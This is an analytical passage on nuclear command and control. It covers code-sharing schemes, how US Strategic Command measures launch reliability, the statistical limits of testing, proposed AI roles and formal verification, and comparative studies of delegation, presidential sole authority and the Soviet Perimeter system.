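Distributing twelve new codes during a crisis would be slow and prone to error, so the officers receive their shares beforehand. A simple way to make the shares useless until needed is to set the launch code equal to the sum of two numbers. Two officers can combine their shares to get the first number, and the commander keeps the second. Even if all twelve officers conspire, they learn only the first number, and the launch code could still be anything. To delegate authority, the commander only has to send the second number. Simmons requires the launch code and the commander's number to change when the commander takes authority back, so that the old message no longer works. He suggests changing the codes daily or storing a list of them in the missile's controller,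 which would also send back proof that the recall had gone through.

Under the formulas for independent holders, this delegation makes wrongful approval more likely. Twelve officers form 66 possible pairs, so with *a* = 0.01, the chance that at least two would wrongly approve is about 0.006, roughly sixty times the figure for two designated officers who must agree. But a failure to act because too few officers respond becomes practically impossible, unless one event disables them all. A scheme that protects against decapitation therefore strongly favors the "always" side, which is a good reason to keep it inactive in peacetime.

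Simmons also describes rules that a plain majority can't express. Lower-ranking officers might need greater numbers, so that two colonels, three majors, or one colonel with two majors could enable a tactical missile. Under a treaty, action could require agreement from the United States and at least two of three allies. With the error rates used above, the chance of failing to act would be about 0.057. Nearly all of that comes from the United States' own chance of failing to act, since no rule can be more responsive than a holder with a veto.

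Basic secret sharing also can't detect a mistyped share. If Officer 3 enters 92 instead of 93, combining it with Officer 1's share gives 91 instead of 42. A missile crew would discover the mistake immediately, because the missile wouldn't launch. Simmons worries more about remote devices, such as mines that a country must switch off before its own convoy passes. The mines can't safely report their status, since an enemy might locate them by their signals. He therefore developed schemes that let the holders check, with high probability, that they have recovered the right code before they use it.

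Secret sharing can thus prove that enough valid shares were used for an action. In its basic form it doesn't identify the holders, because any three of the company's cards produce the same signature. Recording who consented requires an addition, for example a separate digital signature from each person, and even that shows only that someone used the person's key. No version can establish that the holders judged well, since three officers who believe the same false radar track will still recover the correct code.

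The mathematics also allows the holders to be programs. If a command gives two of the five shares in a three-of-five scheme to programs that release them whenever the warning system reports an attack, a false report supplies two of the three required approvals. One mistaken officer can then supply the third, even though the formal rule is still three of five.

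## Official tests of the nuclear command chain

The formulas for shared decisions need an error rate for each holder, but armed forces seldom publish one. For nuclear weapons, the nearest public equivalent comes from US Strategic Command, which plans and directs American nuclear operations. Its *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (SI 526-01, June 2020) sets out how the armed services should measure whether their nuclear weapons would work. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a heavily redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director examined the text in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

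### What the services time and test

The instruction defines "command and control procedures reliability" as the probability that crews receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to commit a nuclear weapon. The services estimate how often a valid order reaches the crew and how often the crew then completes every action within the time limit. If 98% of orders arrived and crews handled 97% of those in time, the reliability would be about 95%.

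The measure is the time from when a headquarters transmits the order to when the weapon is released. In that time, the crew receives and decodes the message, checks that it is valid and authentic, and operates the permissive action links, which are coded locks on the weapons. The measure therefore covers authentication and execution, but not sensing, assessment, recommendation or the president's decision, which all come before the order is transmitted.

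The instruction gives preference to end-to-end tests, which start with an exercise order and finish with a real flight. Where that isn't feasible, a service may split the mission into phases and score each one separately. For land-based missiles, much of the public detail comes from Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023). In a simulated launch, technicians electrically isolate a few silos and launch control centres from the rest of their squadron and install test equipment. Crews then send the launch commands, and the missiles' electronics run through the countdown as far as the signal that would ignite the first stage. Two such tests typically take place each year, at different bases, and together they cover 12 silos and four control centres.

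Scoring rules affect the result. A silo that completes the countdown passes even if it has a fault, provided the fault wouldn't have prevented a launch. A failure caused by the test equipment counts as no test. A test that finds a fault in the UHF radio drawer counts as a success with an anomaly, even though an airborne crew reaches the silos by UHF radio. This may be because the radio link is tested separately.

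Each missile squadron also runs a monthly check, in which crews send commands and queries to the silos on alert and record the responses. The check produces far more data than the simulated launches and leaves the missiles in their normal configuration. But it excludes silos that are off alert or undergoing major modification, and it tests the equipment more than the crew.

Air Force Global Strike Command ranks realism second only to safety and forbids maintenance done solely to make a test succeed. But preparations for a simulated launch begin about six months ahead. Trainers review the crews' instruction 14 weeks before the test, and the testers rehearse the whole sequence about eight weeks before. The crews know that an order is coming and that no missile will fly. The results can show whether the crews know the procedure and whether the equipment works, but not how the crews would behave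 if they believed the order was real.

The instruction also sets grades for radio links. If an attack destroyed the underground control centres, a crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft could launch the missiles by radio through the Airborne Launch Control System. Exercises called Giant Ball test whether the aircraft can make radio contact with the ground. Connectivity of 99% over the previous 12 months is graded green, 97–98% yellow, 96–97% orange and anything below 96% red, or unacceptable. A second table sets grades for two-way voice contact.

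### A figure missing from the planning formula

Strategic Command's planners need to know how likely a weapon is to destroy its target. Part of the answer is the probability of arrival, which the instruction calculates by multiplying four factors:

probability of arrival = survival until launch × weapon system reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − probability of hitting terrain)

Weapon system reliability (WSR) is the chance that the warhead detonates at its intended point, leaving aside enemy action. None of its four factors covers the crew or the order. According to the instruction, the services report the reliability of command procedures to reveal deficiencies and trends, but "it is not used for WSR calculations".

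Hayes illustrates the effect with invented figures. If a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the combined reliability is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. A planner who looks only at the weapon would expect 90 of 100 missiles to work, but the average would be 76.5.

A figure that leaves out the crew can be useful to a planner choosing between two weapons for one target, who may only need to know what each would do once launched. It becomes misleading when someone reads it as the chance that a president's order will destroy the target.

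Multiplying by 0.85 wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because it gives the right average but can hide the worst case. Suppose 100 missiles all depend on one message, which has an 85% chance of getting through. The average is still 76.5 working missiles, but in 15% of cases none launch, and in the rest about 90 work. If the crews instead failed independently, the total would nearly always fall between 68 and 85. A commander would want to know which case applied, and a single reliability figure can't show that.

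### Objections to the measurements

Each service chooses how to calculate the reliability of its command procedures, subject to Strategic Command's approval. The instruction mentions weighted, moving-average and cumulative methods, and the choice can change the result substantially. Suppose a service ran 20 tests a year for ten years, with no failures in the first nine years and four in the tenth. A cumulative method gives 196 successes in 200 tests, or 0.98. A three-year moving average gives 0.93, and the latest year alone gives 0.80. All three figures are correct, so a commander would learn little from comparing bombers measured one way with submarines measured another.

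Hayes finds no rule for how much, if at all, a drop in a radio link's grade should lower the crews' reliability figure. For example, if the airborne link to a missile base fell from 99% to 96.5%, its grade would drop from green to orange. The problem extends beyond this link, because US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 200 separate systems.

Ashton Carter raised the most serious objection before the instruction was issued, in his 1987 essay "Assessing Command System Vulnerability". He argued that nobody could estimate the reliability of a nuclear command system under attack the way engineers estimate the reliability of a missile. In Hayes's account of the argument, the calculation requires assumptions about which command posts survive, how radio waves travel through an atmosphere disturbed by nuclear explosions, and how electromagnetic pulses affect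 circuits. Together these assumptions leave so much uncertainty that a single probability means little.

Carter also pointed out that connectivity changes with time. During an attack, aircraft move in and out of radio range, explosions block some frequencies for a while, backup batteries run down and generators run out of fuel. A link might work at minute 5, fail at minute 12 and return at minute 40. "Connectivity of 97%" has a clear meaning for a year of peacetime exercises, but in a war the link has to work during the few minutes when an order must get through.

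Peacetime experience is weak evidence of how the nuclear command system would perform in war. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he hadn't lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. No one attacked the system during that time. Hyten added that he couldn't really explain why he had never lost contact, because engineers had built the system some 50 years earlier along many different pathways.

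Wartime crews would also improvise, which the system's procedures are partly meant to prevent. A realistic test would have to let crews look for ways around a broken link or a missing code, which could teach them to bypass the controls that prevent an unauthorised launch. Hayes concludes that the command system that would operate in war can't be tested in peace. That goes a little too far, since exercises can cut links without warning and measure how long crews take to find another approved route. But they can't reproduce a nuclear attack on the whole system at once.

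The instruction directly supports several of Hayes's criticisms. It leaves crew reliability out of the arrival formula, lets the services choose their methods and permits tests in separate phases. Other criticisms are based on what is missing from the released text. Hayes suggests that Strategic Command has no consistent way to turn weaknesses in individual links into an overall reliability figure, but a method could exist in the redacted passages or in another document. The redacted information includes how many tests the services must run, what statistical confidence they need and how reliable the deployed systems are. Strategic Command may also have revised the instruction since 2020, as Hayes acknowledges.

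Carter's broadest conclusion is that these measurements may give commanders, and especially presidents, an illusion of control that makes them more willing to use nuclear weapons. The instruction contains no evidence about how presidents think, and it isn't clear that any president has seen these figures. Carter's argument also doesn't prove that the radio grades are wrong. They are a sensible way to find radios that need repair, and are misleading only if someone treats them as a forecast of wartime performance.

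### Only one kind of failure

The measure is how often a launch follows a valid order, so it covers failure to act but not wrongful action. A crew that launched on any message, including a forged one, could score 100% if all the test messages were valid.

The measure could even count a useful safeguard as a defect. If an extra authentication step stopped forged orders but made crews miss the deadline on 2% of genuine ones, measured reliability would fall by about two percentage points, and the figure wouldn't reflect the benefit. A crew that paused to question a genuine but strange order would also lower the score if it then missed the deadline.

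*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the separate rules Strategic Command uses to handle false warnings of attack. Safety rules and codes also guard against unauthorised launches. But the released parts of SI 526-01 contain no matching figure for how often a crew would act on an invalid order, so readers can't tell how much protection against wrongful action the services give up to make launching on command more likely.

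### What a clean record can prove

A system with a perfect test record can still fail. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn) when *p* is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so pn is about 3 and *p* is about 3/n.

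Statisticians often call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A single failure raises that limit to about 4.7/*n*.

A year's simulated launches test only twelve silos. If all twelve succeeded and each counted as an independent trial, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 25% on the failure rate. (The exact formula, which is better for small samples, gives 22%.) Ten years without a failure would lower the limit to 2.5% for the silos, with 120 tested, and to about 7.5% for the control centres, because the tests cover only four of them a year. The real limits are probably higher, because silos tested in the same week share crews, equipment and messages.

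| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Years at 12 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 |

The limits in the first few rows may be low enough for failure to act, since most of the force would still launch if a tenth of the missiles failed independently. But a limit of one in a thousand per occasion would be too high for wrongful launch, because one event could kill millions of people. Wrongful launch therefore requires the strongest evidence, but the tests provide the least information about it.

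Small samples also make a decline in reliability hard to detect. SI 526-01 requires annual follow-up tests large enough to detect a specified drop in a weapon's reliability, though the military redacted the size of the drop. Suppose reliability fell from 95% to 85%, and the service raised an alarm whenever at least three of 12 tests failed. The service would catch the decline only about a quarter of the time. An alarm at two failures would catch it a little over half the time, but would also go off about one year in eight when reliability had not changed. The monthly checks help by adding data on the equipment.

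The rule of three also requires the system to stay the same. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the software that processes incoming orders in the launch control centres typically changes every six months. Testers check each new version, but earlier failure-free trials count fully only if the change didn't affect anything that matters.

### Where AI would enter

Strategic Command wants to use AI in this system. In 2024 its leaders said that AI could help the command gain "decision advantage" and could monitor networks and respond to problems in them, and that people would always stay in control. Richard Correll, a later commander, lists sensing, analysis, planning, logistics, and command and control as uses for AI. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him as saying that the nation that first harnesses AI responsibly for these purposes will have a "possibly existential advantage".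 He also wants to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation.

Air Force and Space Force officers describe similar uses in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. They want AI to speed up decisions, send orders to the forces quickly and securely, and help with intelligence and maintenance. They insist that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons, but they would accept a human who is "at least on the loop". Written US policy is stricter, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

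Some of these uses would affect the existing reliability figure. If AI rerouted an order around a failed radio, more crews would receive it in time and the figure would rise. Sensing, analysis and planning happen before the order goes out, so the figure doesn't measure them. If a program mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a president believed the warning, and every crew carried out the resulting order within the time limit, the command procedures would have a measured reliability of 100%.

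Hayes argues that modernisation requires additional measurements. For AI components, he would measure detection accuracy, rates of false alarms and missed detections, resistance to inputs designed to deceive them, and the timing of exchanges between people and software. For the network, he would measure how often the system correctly verifies that messages are genuine and unaltered, and how well it switches between satellite, airborne and ground links. He would also calculate crew reliability separately for different conditions, such as no cyberattack, a blocked intrusion and degraded operations. He wants an estimate for the whole system that includes common-cause failures, because missiles, submarines and bombers share some communications.

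If tests measured false alarms and message checks, the statistics would cover wrongful action. Reporting reliability separately for each condition would also partly answer Carter's objection, because it would replace one misleading average with several clear figures. But planners would still have to guess how likely each condition is, and they would have no tests of the worst ones.

AI also makes the sampling problem harder. A report on the civil nuclear industry, quoted by MeriTalk, found that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a larger system. Testers can still apply the rule of three to an AI component, but the result holds only for inputs like those in the test. A missile attack would probably produce inputs that nobody had recorded.

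Andrew Fishberg uses self-driving cars to make the same point in a chapter of *On The Horizon* (Horschig, 2025), a collection from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Human drivers have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about a billion hours of driving, or more than 110,000 years, and any change to the software would restart the count. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a death.

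### Proof instead of testing

Fishberg recommends formal verification where possible. Engineers write a mathematical model of the system and a precise requirement, then prove that the model always meets the requirement, instead of testing many cases. Similarly, bridge engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear from the known properties of steel and concrete, instead of loading it until it collapses.

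A proof can cover every possible combination of sensor readings without any tests. As a simple example, suppose a warning program scores each object as 0.6 times its heat reading plus 0.4 times its speed reading, and raises an alarm when the score is above 0.7. If harmless objects never produce a reading above 0.6 on either sensor, their score can't exceed 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6, so the program will never raise an alarm for one.

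Now suppose reflected sunlight gives a harmless object a heat reading of 0.9. With a speed reading of 0.6, its score is 0.78 and the alarm goes off. The proof was valid, but its assumption about harmless objects was false. Real neural networks chain together many such calculations, which makes useful limits much harder to prove, and any such proof would also depend on its assumptions.

Proofs also make parts easier to replace. If engineers change a sensor, they need to check only that the new one meets the proof's assumptions, instead of repeating every test of the full system. This would be valuable in NC3 if someone could accurately model the relevant parts. Many of them are decades old, and they share no common operating system or programming language.

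Fishberg thinks strong guarantees are possible when AI looks for patterns in numerical sensor data, because engineers can state the requirements as numbers, though the techniques for neural networks are still new. He doesn't expect comparable guarantees for software that summarises intelligence or recommends a strategy. He supports this with a theorem showing that a classifier can't have equal error rates of every kind across groups unless the groups have the same underlying rates or the classifier is perfect. The theorem rules out one idea of an unbiased system, but a simpler obstacle is that nobody has written a mathematical definition of a good intelligence summary that software could be proved to meet.

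For such software, Fishberg relies instead on independent audits, competing analyses and explanations that people can check. All three depend on the human reviewer staying alert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that people who defer too much to AI can go from making the final decision to merely observing it.

Graciolli and Amin argue in *You Don't Know Jack About Formal Verification* that AI is removing the labour of writing proofs, so that ordinary software can be proved correct and not just tested. In a launch control centre, engineers could try to prove that the software processing incoming orders never accepts a message that fails its authentication check. This would cover a form of wrongful action that the reliability figure leaves out. The proof wouldn't protect against a stolen code, or against a genuine order that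 a president gave because of a false warning.

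## Comparative and archival studies of who can launch nuclear weapons

Scholars have compared how states organise their command chains to study two things that official tests of launch crews don't show: who could launch a nuclear weapon without a valid order, and what would happen if the people at the top were dead or out of contact. They use declassified orders, interviews with retired officials and evidence of where each state keeps its warheads.

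### From the American system to a general theory

Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer, argued in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985) that the command system was more vulnerable than the weapons. Most analysts in the early 1980s compared the superpowers by counting the missiles and bombers that would survive a first strike, but an attack on headquarters and communication links could leave most of those weapons intact and nobody able to order their use. Leaders who know this have a reason to launch early, while the links still work.

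In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that so many people would be ready to fire during a high alert that the president would act less as a trigger than as a safety catch on everyone else's triggers. Killing the president might then release the weapons instead of disabling them. Bracken also compared the superpowers' alerts to the mobilisations of 1914, when each army's precautions alarmed the others.

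An attack on Washington could therefore cause either a failure to act or a wrongful action, depending on what lower commanders can physically do once they lose contact. In the early 1990s the political scientist Peter Feaver used this difference to distinguish two kinds of control. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the ability to use the weapons, so the force cannot fire if it loses contact with them. Specialists call this failing safe, or failing impotent. Under delegative control, lower commanders have that ability, so the force can still fire, with or without permission, which specialists call failing deadly.

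Feaver wanted to predict what new nuclear states would choose, but he had to extrapolate largely from the United States because reliable evidence about other states was scarce. One of his predictions was that leaders who trusted their officers would delegate more.

### When leaders give up control

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects that Feaver's two categories treat control as fixed. Leaders don't fire nuclear weapons themselves, so any state that wants to use its weapons must eventually hand them to people who can. He considers when a state does this to be the useful question. He is concerned with effective control, so by "delegate" he means handing over the ability to use a weapon, regardless of who has formal authority to use it.

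Some states delegate launch authority in peacetime, either because they trust their procedures and personnel enough to accept the risk or because they expect their communications to fail as soon as fighting starts. The first reason applied to much of the US force during the Cold War. Narang thinks Pakistan may briefly have delegated for the second reason after its 1998 tests, when it fought India at Kargil without a dedicated nuclear command network.

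He now expects Pakistan to delegate early in a crisis. In peacetime it appears to store warheads apart from missiles, but if the Indian army mobilised, it would probably arm its short-range Nasr missiles and move them toward the front. There might then be few physical barriers to stop a battery from firing. Each brigadier with a Nasr battery who lost contact would have to judge whether the state was about to fall, so Pakistan might have ten red lines instead of one. North Korea has similar reasons to delegate early, especially if, as rumoured, it once relied on its mobile phone network for nuclear command.

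Other states may wait until the middle of a war. South Africa planned to reveal or test a bomb if it was losing, hoping that the United States would step in. Israel's defence minister reportedly ordered some visible nuclear preparations during the 1973 war for the same purpose, although Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, denied that they had coerced him. China has traditionally waited longest, storing warheads separately from missiles and rehearsing how to fit and launch them after a nuclear attack. The timing can also differ within one arsenal, since a state that tightly controls its land missiles may send submarines to sea with everything their crews need to launch.

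In *Beyond the Rubicon*, Arceneaux (2019) reduces the timings to three and adds signs an outsider might observe. His later essay applies the same types to Russia.

| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| When commanders gain the ability to fire | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
| Warheads in peacetime | Fitted to missiles or aircraft | Close to their delivery systems | Separate and dispersed |
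| Coded locks | Few or none | Bypassable, if present | Extensive |
| Main danger | Accident or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Loss of the ability to retaliate |
| Examples | Britain, France | Pakistan, Russia, probably North Korea | India, China, apartheid South Africa |

Arceneaux predicts that a state will choose conditional control if it faces both an enemy with stronger conventional forces and serious domestic threats to its government. Pakistan fits, because coups and extremism favour central control in peacetime, while the threat from India's army favours early release in a crisis. A strong foreign enemy alone leads to delegative control, as in Cold War France, and domestic threats alone lead to assertive control, as in South Africa. If neither threat is serious, the choice depends on how much independence the armed forces have. British officers received control of the weapons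 because they had a great deal of independence, while Indian officers had little and were not given control.

Interviews with political and military officials in India, Pakistan and South Africa support the explanation for those three countries and count against the prediction that trust leads to delegation. South Africa's government relied on its generals to survive, but it refused their requests for nuclear capabilities that would have meant giving field commanders control. Pakistan has a long record of conflict between soldiers and politicians, but it plans to delegate early in a crisis.

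Arceneaux counts seven correct predictions out of eight, leaving out North Korea for lack of data. The prediction was wrong for Israel, where the armed forces are influential but civilians appear to control the nuclear weapons. The score is less impressive than it sounds because the eight cases cover only seven countries, with France apparently counted once before 1991 and once after. Also, three of the theory's five possible routes to an outcome are each supported by only one case, and one person judged both the causes and the outcomes.

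Arceneaux's claim about crisis stability matters more for policy. In the later essay, he argues that early delegation can lead to nuclear use even if neither side crosses the other's red line. Suppose Russia fears an attack on territory it regards as vital and starts moving warheads from its 12 central storage sites to missile bases. More people can then fire a weapon by mistake or without permission. Western intelligence agencies see the movement but can't tell whether it is a precaution or preparation for a strike. If NATO, or Ukraine with NATO's help, attacks the warheads in transit, Russia has a reason to use the rest before it loses them.

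This describes Russia's shorter-range weapons better than its intercontinental missiles, many of which stand on alert with warheads already fitted. But Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, supports the general point that the change of posture is dangerous. He opposes taking US missiles off alert partly because both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike.

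*Beyond the Rubicon*'s conclusion that assertive control is the safest type is less certain. The essay itself notes that a slow, centralised force may tempt an enemy to try to destroy it in one blow. Early delegation may also prevent some wars, because an enemy that expects to lose control of events has a reason not to invade. Assertive control probably reduces the risk of nuclear use in a crisis if the weapons and their command links can survive an attack. China came closest to meeting that condition among the regional powers, but its new submarines may require earlier delegation, and the Pentagon has reported that China is moving toward launching on warning.

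### Two-person rules, coded locks and pre-delegation

States build these types of control from a few basic devices. The two-person rule, the simplest form of "both must agree", reduces wrongful action but increases failures to act.

The US missile force offsets that drawback with a second rule. Knight-Boyle, in *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes squadrons of 50 missiles and five launch crews. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Three entire crews could refuse without stopping the launch. At least one officer in each of four crews would have to refuse to block it.

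Suppose each officer fails to carry out 5% of valid orders and wrongly approves 1% of invalid ones, the rates used earlier for independent holders. A single crew would then fail to carry out almost 10% of valid orders, but the squadron would fail to carry out only about 0.04%. Two crews would wrongly approve about one invalid order in ten million. Both error rates are lower than a single officer's, as long as the crews err independently.

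The five crews wouldn't err independently if the order itself were the problem, because they all receive the same message and check its codes against a sealed card. The message, reportedly about 150 characters long, doesn't include the president's reasons for the order. Knight-Boyle points out that officers in an underground bunker have no basis for judging whether an order is lawful and must presume it is. The rule therefore offers hardly any protection against a mistake higher up, though it guards well against a rogue officer.

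Permissive action links, the coded locks on the weapons, reduce unauthorised use but raise the risk that a crew will be unable to act because the code hasn't reached it. Modern versions allow only a limited number of attempts. Narang stresses that these locks can only delay someone who has the weapon and enough time. They also stop restraining a crew once it receives the code, which may happen well before any order to fire.

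States have disagreed about whether the locks' protection is worth the dependence. Arceneaux reports that Pakistan turned down American locks because it feared they would contain a hidden means of disabling its weapons, and that it developed its own locks instead. Britain also declined American locks, preferring to trust its officers. The crew of a British missile submarine can therefore launch without a code from London. If the submarine loses contact with the government, the captain's reported options include striking the attacker's capital, joining the US command, sailing to Australia or using personal judgement. American submarine crews could also technically launch without outside codes until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device.

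Pre-delegation gives lower commanders permission, before a crisis, to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower first approved it for air defence in April 1956. He asked his advisers whether a commander who saw a flock of enemy bombers on radar, about to attack, would not use every weapon available. By 1959 his instructions also let certain senior commanders order nuclear retaliation for a major attack if they couldn't reach the president in time. According to Feaver and Geers in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, up to seven commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

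Pre-delegation protects against the loss of the leadership and costs almost nothing, whereas communications that could survive any attack would be enormously expensive, if they were possible at all. It also avoids a problem with passing command automatically to the next surviving official, which is that several people could each believe they were in charge if communication links failed and then recovered.

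Pre-delegation raises the risk of wrongful action. A commander who must be able to act when all communications are cut needs all the codes in advance, so a coded lock can't restrain that person. Feaver and Geers add that the commander must also be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Simmons's scheme for splitting a code among twelve officers avoids part of this problem, because no officer could act alone. Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation stronger for defensive weapons, which have only moments to work and would mostly explode over North America instead of the enemy's territory, though allies beneath the explosions might have disagreed.

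Declassified records show that in January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian attack could start a nuclear war if the president was out of reach. Kennedy did not change the instructions that allowed this. Until 1968, standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, regardless of which country had attacked or whether the attack was nuclear. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this, and the revised orders allowed only a conventional response to a conventional attack.

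Knight-Boyle concludes that the United States has since abolished pre-delegation, and that the last formal authority, held by the air defence commander, apparently ended in 1992. Feaver and Geers say that the public doesn't know whether any pre-delegated authority remains. Their conclusion is safer, because Furtherance stayed secret for more than four decades.

### One person's decision

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. In 1945 a general drafted the order to bomb Hiroshima, and the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, the army chief of staff wrote that nobody was to release a third bomb over Japan without the president's express authority.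 Truman said in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb, and that September it became formal policy that the president would decide.

Soviet missiles changed the purpose of the rule. Knight-Boyle finds that the main argument for it is now that one person can decide quickly. The president may have less than ten minutes to decide after learning of an incoming attack. A military aide stays nearby with a list of prepared strike options, which a former aide compared to a Denny's breakfast menu. The president reads a code from a card to prove their identity, but nobody else has to agree with the decision. The Pentagon's command centre can send the order within about a minute, and land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes later.

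Officials have tried to add informal checks on a president's power to launch. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a similar instruction near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Neither man could lawfully have stopped a valid order, and officers had no duty to follow such instructions over the president's.

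Feaver divides the problem into cases where the military wakes up the president, because an attack seems to be under way, and cases where the president wakes up the military. Defenders of the present system think existing procedures handle the second kind reasonably well. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have answered an unexplained order by asking for more information. Officers must also refuse an illegal order. Weaver, who also doubts that a president could start a nuclear war on a whim, concedes there isn't much protection against one who becomes erratic during a war, when a strike is much easier to justify and officers have less reason to question it.

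Reformers want a formal check on the president's power to launch nuclear weapons. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any first use. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would require the defence secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except under enemy attack. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, rejects a role for Congress but supports agreement within the executive branch. He argues that this would preserve most of the president's authority and spare officers from having to judge an order's legality themselves.

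Knight-Boyle is more sceptical of a second approval. The second official might be dead, unreachable or opposed to the launch, and the United States would then fail to act. A defence secretary whom the president appointed and can dismiss may not be much of a check. She also doubts that an unelected official's veto would be constitutional. She suggests that sole authority may be the best available arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove the danger.

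The objection about delay is strong for retaliation but much weaker for first use, when a few more hours would rarely matter. Singh sees deadlock as the main difficulty for first use, since an adversary that knew two officials could disagree might doubt American threats. That is a real drawback, but it has to be weighed against the danger of one person starting a nuclear war. Other states have accepted some of it. Singh counts China, India, Israel and Pakistan among those that decide more collectively, and Arceneaux describes a Russian procedure that involves the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

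A second approval would also protect against fewer errors than its supporters might hope. If the rule didn't apply under enemy attack, it wouldn't apply during a convincing false alarm either. Even without that exception, a second approval would add little if both officials relied on the same false warning. The reform would help most when the facts are clear but the president's judgement has failed, and in that case the argument for it seems stronger than Knight-Boyle allows.

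### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders in a first strike, and its solution was partly automated. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand in the West, went on duty in 1985. The fullest popular account is *The Dead Hand* (2009) by the journalist David Hoffman, who drew on interviews and Soviet officials' papers.

In Hoffman's account, three conditions had to hold before a launch. The leadership had to have switched the system on in advance, presumably during a crisis. Sensors measuring signs such as light, radiation and ground shock had to indicate nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Communication with the political and military leadership had to be lost. If all three conditions held, a few officers in a deep bunker were to launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

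In the Perimeter system, people gave permission beforehand and took the last step, while machines sensed the attack, checked the communication links and carried the order. This is pre-delegation in which hardware checks two of the conditions. It reduces the risk of failing to act without giving many commanders launch authority in peacetime. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on the system, argued that it also reduced the risk of wrongful action. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that if the warning proved true, retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed.

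The conditions were less independent than they look. A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, from an accident or a terrorist bomb, could have set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time. The officers in the bunker would have been the remaining safeguard, but because they were isolated, they would have struggled to find out what had happened. They could have confirmed that the system reported all three conditions, but not whether the Soviet Union was at war.

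Accounts disagree about whether those officers had a real choice, or were part of the system at all. Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version but that the leadership rejected it. Yarynich also insisted that people made the final decision. But when an American contractor interviewed former Soviet officials in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, described a system that would launch automatically once sensors detected an attack. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that engineers had developed such a system but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it.

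Some of the disagreement may come from using "automatic" for different steps. Blair, who brought the system to wide attention in 1993, wrote that the command rockets could fire missiles without help from the crews at the silos. That can be true even if a crew in the bunker had to launch the rockets first. Feaver and Geers mention Dead Hand only in passing, as an example of partly automatic retaliation. The version with officers in the bunker is better supported, mainly because Yarynich had inside knowledge of the system, but no public document establishes how much discretion the officers' orders gave them. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but he did not explain how it worked at that time.

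### Few states and secret records

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, which is too few to separate the effects of geography, domestic politics, technology and military culture. Reclassifying a single country can change the result. If Israel's generals turned out to hold more control than outsiders believe, Arceneaux's theory would fit every case.

Secrecy also creates a risk of circular reasoning. Narang admits that scholars, himself included, have often inferred a state's command arrangements from its nuclear strategy. Those inferences can't be used as evidence that strategy determines command. Interviews help, but officials have reasons to shape what they say. Pakistan, for example, benefits if India believes that a battery cut off from headquarters would fire, and if Washington believes that no battery could fire without permission. Better evidence often comes from arrangements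 that no longer exist, such as Eisenhower's instructions or South Africa's dismantled arsenal.

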